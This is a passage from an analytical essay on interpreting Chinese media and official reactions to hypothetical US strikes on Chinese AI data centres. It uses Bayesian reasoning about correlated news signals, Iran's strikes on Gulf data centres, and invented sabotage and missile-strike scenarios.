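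Chinese readers mostly saw the think tank described as recommending an attack, which is more alarming than planning for one. Guancha wrote in its headline that the think tank was proposing to attack Chinese data centres, and Hu Xijin, the former *Global Times* editor, wrote that it was openly advocating military strikes.

### China's reaction in September 2026

Guancha's article, published on the morning of 4 September, called the idea dangerous but did not call for retaliation. It said that a think-tank report was not American policy and that competition over technology was no reason for war. The next evening Kankan News, another Shanghai outlet, posted a video in which the AI researcher Peng Jiahao compared AGI to the internet rather than to nuclear weapons and said the Americans were getting anxious.

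Hu's article, which appeared on the website of the broadcaster Phoenix late on 4 September, was much fiercer. He wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond by attacking American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific. He said it must also hit targets in the United States itself, and that an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead would cost only a few hundred million yuan, which China could easily afford. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

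Hu said that he was writing as a private person, a retired journalist with an online following, and that officials on both sides do not discuss such scenarios in public. The website labelled the article as user-uploaded. A foreign government can therefore infer almost nothing from the article's form about what Chinese leaders have decided.

Hu's argument is also poor evidence of domestic pressure, because it is about deterrence. He argues that Washington might attack if it believed China would not strike back, so China should make the consequences plain. He doesn't claim that the Chinese public would punish its leaders for restraint. An analyst who cited him to show that Beijing would have no choice but to retaliate would be adding that claim, which is the most important part of the argument.

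Someone updated the article at 7.22 the next morning, so it stayed up at least overnight. Censors may have approved of it, thought it harmless or not got round to it. Officials may also have been glad for Americans to read a threat that the government had not made. But the fact that the article stayed up doesn't show what censors would allow after a real attack. "China should hit American soil" was a warning to Washington in September 2026, but on the day after a strike it would be a demand on Xi Jinping, and people would see if he didn't meet it.

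Official comments were milder, and none of those described here was about the CNAS report. On 30 July, according to Xinhua, the defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, opposed turning AI into a weapon and starting a new arms race over it. Xinhua also reported that on 24 August a foreign ministry spokesman accused American officials of "technological bullying" after they attacked Chinese technology companies on social media.

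Jiang took questions again on 24 September. Xinhua's selection of his answers covered a security forum, a hospital ship and Taiwan, but not data centres. He had nothing to announce that day, according to the transcript in 中国军网's *2026年9月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), so the subjects depended on what journalists asked. One journalist asked about an American official's confirmation that the United States had weapons in orbit. Jiang warned of an arms race in space but made no threats.

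This doesn't prove that officials ignored the CNAS report. The foreign ministry holds briefings on most working days, and a spokesman may have answered a question about the report at one of them. Even a furious answer would have ranked near the bottom of the scale of official statements.

If officials did keep quiet, they had ordinary reasons. Ministries reply to foreign officials more readily than to think tanks, and that summer's diplomacy gave Beijing another reason. 愛傳媒's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026), a Taiwanese article citing Reuters, says the Chinese and US governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety for mid-September. Xi and President Trump expected to meet on 24 September, the day of Jiang's briefing. A government with those plans would avoid a quarrel over a think-tank report whether or not its public was angry about it.

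The Taiwanese article also dates Hu's piece to 5 September, though he published it half an hour before midnight on the 4th. The error is harmless here, but a similar one during a crisis could mislead an analyst about whether public anger or an official statement came first.

### Ten signs with one cause

A keyword search for those days would have found four hostile Chinese items about the report, but they overlap a great deal. One was a Guancha news story, and another was a copy of it that China.com's military channel ran the same day. The other two were opinions from Kankan and Hu. Kankan's post repeats Guancha's phrase about a report smelling strongly of gunpowder. Hu quotes William Hartung, an American arms analyst and critic of Stokes, in exactly the Chinese words that Guancha had used that morning.

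Ordinary copying is enough to explain that. After an attack, an order from the propaganda department could have the same effect on hundreds of outlets, so counting outlets could badly mislead an analyst.

Suppose again that the analyst starts with a 30% chance that leaders are boxed in. The propaganda department orders an angry tone in 80% of the cases where they are and 60% of the cases where they aren't. Once it has given the order, each outlet publishes something fierce 95% of the time. Without the order, each does so 10% of the time. If leaders are boxed in, the chance that one particular outlet sounds fierce is

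0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78

If they are not, it is 0.61. One fierce article therefore has a diagnostic value of about 1.3 and raises the estimate from 30% to 35%. An analyst who treats three such articles as independent will multiply by 1.3 three times and arrive at 47%. But the articles share a cause, so the chance of seeing all three when leaders are boxed in is really

0.80 × 0.95³ + 0.20 × 0.10³ ≈ 0.686

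and the chance when they aren't is about 0.515. The correct estimate is

(0.30 × 0.686) / (0.30 × 0.686 + 0.70 × 0.515) ≈ 36%

| Fierce articles | Estimate if the analyst assumes independence | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 47% | 36% |
| 10 | 83% | 36% |

The correct figure stops rising because the articles are evidence only of whether the department gave the order. An analyst with a stolen copy of the order would also arrive at 36%, and reading another hundred newspapers wouldn't raise that figure.

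A sign with a separate cause would help much more. If it were three times as likely when domestic pressure constrains leaders as when it doesn't, it would by itself raise the probability that they are constrained from 36% to 63%. Such signs are hard to find in China, where the party controls the police and the platforms as well as the press. Satellite images and foreign companies' records of network failures are harder for the party to influence, but they mostly show what was damaged. Evidence of what leaders fear would have to come from someone close to them.

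The same arithmetic applies to calm. If twenty newspapers all play down an attack, they may be following one instruction.

### The data centres Iran hit

Iran's strikes in the Gulf are the closest real case. *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026) describes how Iran answered the American and Israeli attack of 28 February with missiles and drones, some of which struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Banks and payment platforms lost services. A month later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran then named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets. Vogt and Kollars think Iran wanted to punish American companies and the local organisations that relied on them, and to threaten further attacks.

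Many people in the two countries presumably noticed that payments were failing, but outsiders could see very little of what they wanted their governments to do about it. Both states prosecute people for what they write online and allow little independent protest. Foreigners make up roughly nine-tenths of the Emirates' population and about half of Bahrain's, and they risk deportation if they offend the authorities. In Bahrain, a Sunni monarchy rules a largely Shia citizenry, so opinions about Iran may divide by sect for reasons unrelated to data centres.

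No published measure of public demands for retaliation seems to exist for either country. Counting Emirati posts would not have provided one, because people might have written only what was safe. Iran was also hitting airports and hotels in the region, so nobody could have said how much of any anger was about Amazon's buildings.

The case is more useful for showing how the public finds out about an attack. When a data centre that handles payments fails, its customers notice within minutes. A centre that only trains AI models may have no customers, so its owner could lose months of work without anyone outside the company noticing. The centres a rival would most want to destroy may therefore be among the easiest to attack without the public learning of it, provided the attack leaves no visible damage.

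### Sabotage that the victim can hide

Suppose a Chinese company is training a new model at a remote desert site. Malware disables the cooling one night, and the heat ruins thousands of processors and starts a small fire. Nobody is hurt. Engineers find the malware two days later, and the security services suspect the United States.

In the first hours, a few people in the nearest town might post about smoke or a power cut. The company might announce maintenance, or say nothing. Over the following days, the posts about smoke might disappear, a product launch might be delayed, and investigators might question staff. Nobody would publicly call for revenge, publish editorials or gather outside the embassy.

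An analyst could say with some confidence that the public was putting no pressure on the leaders, because people can't demand revenge for an attack they haven't heard of. But the leaders might still retaliate. The security chiefs, the company and perhaps the army would know about the attack, and any of them could press for retaliation, the first sign of which might be a fire at an American data centre six months later.

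The leaders might be silent for several reasons. They might still believe the fire was an accident, or be unsure who caused it. They might know who did it and prefer to avoid a confrontation. They might be embarrassed that foreigners had got into their most important computers, or be preparing retaliation and not want to warn anyone. Deleted posts about the fire wouldn't show which explanation is right, since local officials often suppress news of industrial accidents.

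### How far secrecy protects both sides

Some people see such silence as a reason to prefer covert attacks. If the attacker doesn't claim responsibility, the victim's leaders aren't publicly humiliated. They can call the damage an accident and hold back without looking weak. If they do retaliate, they can also do it secretly, so the attacker's public won't demand further retaliation. Stokes's remark that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation fits this view.

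Censorship can help a government avoid pressure to retaliate. Beijing kept its losses at Galwan secret for eight months while it negotiated, and Iranian officials played down the strike near Isfahan in April 2024. Both governments avoided having to explain to an angry public why they were not hitting back harder.

But the attack has to stay secret. If there is a 5% chance each week that someone reveals it, the chance that it is still secret after 20 weeks is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An American president might be tempted to boast, and officials who opposed the operation might talk to reporters. Foreign companies could notice that a site that normally uses as much electricity as a city had gone dark. Once the attack became public, Chinese leaders would face questions about why they had hidden it as well as why they had tolerated it. They might then be under more pressure than if they had announced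 it on the first day.

Secrecy also doesn't reduce pressure from officials who already know about the strike. And because it prevents public calls for restraint as well as for retaliation, it may make a covert reply easier for a leader to order.

A larger attack is also harder to pass off as an accident. One fire may be believable, but if the attacker had to damage dozens of sites to delay Chinese AI by more than a year, few people would believe the damage was all accidental.

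Hendrycks and his colleagues want the expectation of sabotage to deter states, so somebody in the other government also has to understand that the sabotage happened and why. An attacker could explain this privately, but a victim who was unsure who caused the damage might ignore the message or retaliate against the wrong country.

### A disclosed strike without deaths

In the next invented case, the United States warns the staff to leave, waits an hour, and destroys the same site with cruise missiles, killing nobody. The president announces the strike on television.

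Videos of the explosions would appear on Chinese platforms within minutes, followed by insults against America and jokes about Chinese air defences. The platforms would probably restrict searches while they waited for instructions. The foreign ministry would condemn the attack, and *People's Daily* might print nothing authoritative until the leaders had agreed on a position. Over the next few days, China would probably impose sanctions, hold military exercises and post extra police around American missions.

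Most of these reactions would follow whether or not leaders felt forced to retaliate. Exercises and sanctions could be the start of a military response or a substitute for one, and the experiments with Chinese respondents suggest that many people would accept an economic measure. Officials could express fury to prepare the public for war, to calm it or to frighten Washington.

There would also be no funerals where angry people could see how many others felt the same way, so private anger would be less likely to turn into pressure that leaders had to deal with.

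A change in what Hu says could be a useful sign. Another call for missiles on American soil would only repeat what he has already said, but if he fell silent or started to praise patience, officials would very likely have told him to. That would suggest that they wanted room to hold back, as would the disappearance of his September article. Neither sign would show whether they could hold back safely.

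If China did strike back, there would be a strong explanation other than domestic pressure. China would still have other data centres, and its leaders would want to deter the Americans from bombing those too. They might retaliate for that reason even if the public had barely reacted. An American threat of further strikes would strengthen that military motive, but it could also add to domestic pressure, since Chinese respondents have disapproved of concessions made under American threats.

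Delaney suggests that people who favour mutual sabotage over an unrestrained race should want data centres in remote places, away from other infrastructure, so that rivals could attack them with less loss of life. Remote siting would probably also reduce the demand for revenge, though an attacker could never be certain that a building was empty.

### A disclosed strike with deaths

Suppose, finally, that the warning doesn't get through. The missiles kill 60 people on the night shift and in a dormitory next door.

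After a deadly strike, angry posts would be nearly useless as evidence that public pressure had left leaders little choice but to retaliate. If such posts appeared in 98% of the cases where it had and 95% of the cases where it hadn't, they would raise the estimated probability from 30% to only 31%. The deaths would be a much better reason to raise it, because more people would want retaliation and fewer would settle for sanctions. The analyst should make that adjustment once, on learning of the deaths, and not again for each angry post about them.

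In the first hours, relatives would post the names of missing workers and hospitals might appeal for blood. Censors would probably remove unofficial death tolls. Over the next few days, there would be funerals, official tributes and attempts to march, and people would ask why nobody had evacuated the dormitory. Outsiders would be least likely to see posts blaming the leaders, an honest early count of the dead, or any argument among commanders. If the government shut down the internet, they would see almost nothing.

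Official decisions would deserve closer attention than online posts, especially a threat that named a target and a date, a delay in publishing the death toll, or police turning mourners back from the American embassy. None of these would be conclusive. A delayed death toll, for example, might only mean that rescuers were still counting.

China's response to the 1999 bombing of its Belgrade embassy is weak evidence that it would accept an apology for a deliberate strike. It accepted an apology and compensation for three deaths then, but the Americans said that they had hit the wrong building. A president who has announced on television that the data centre was the target can apologise only for the deaths, and Chinese leaders would find it much harder to present that as a satisfactory end to the matter.

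The speed of any retaliation would also help to explain it. If Chinese missiles hit an American base six hours after the strike, public demands would be an unlikely cause, since most people would still be learning what had happened. The armed forces might have been following an existing plan for attacks on the mainland, or might have feared that more missiles were coming. Retaliation after two weeks of funerals would be more consistent with public pressure, but the government might also have spent those weeks choosing a target. Even a very fast response could be partly due to public anger if leaders expected that anger and acted before it appeared.
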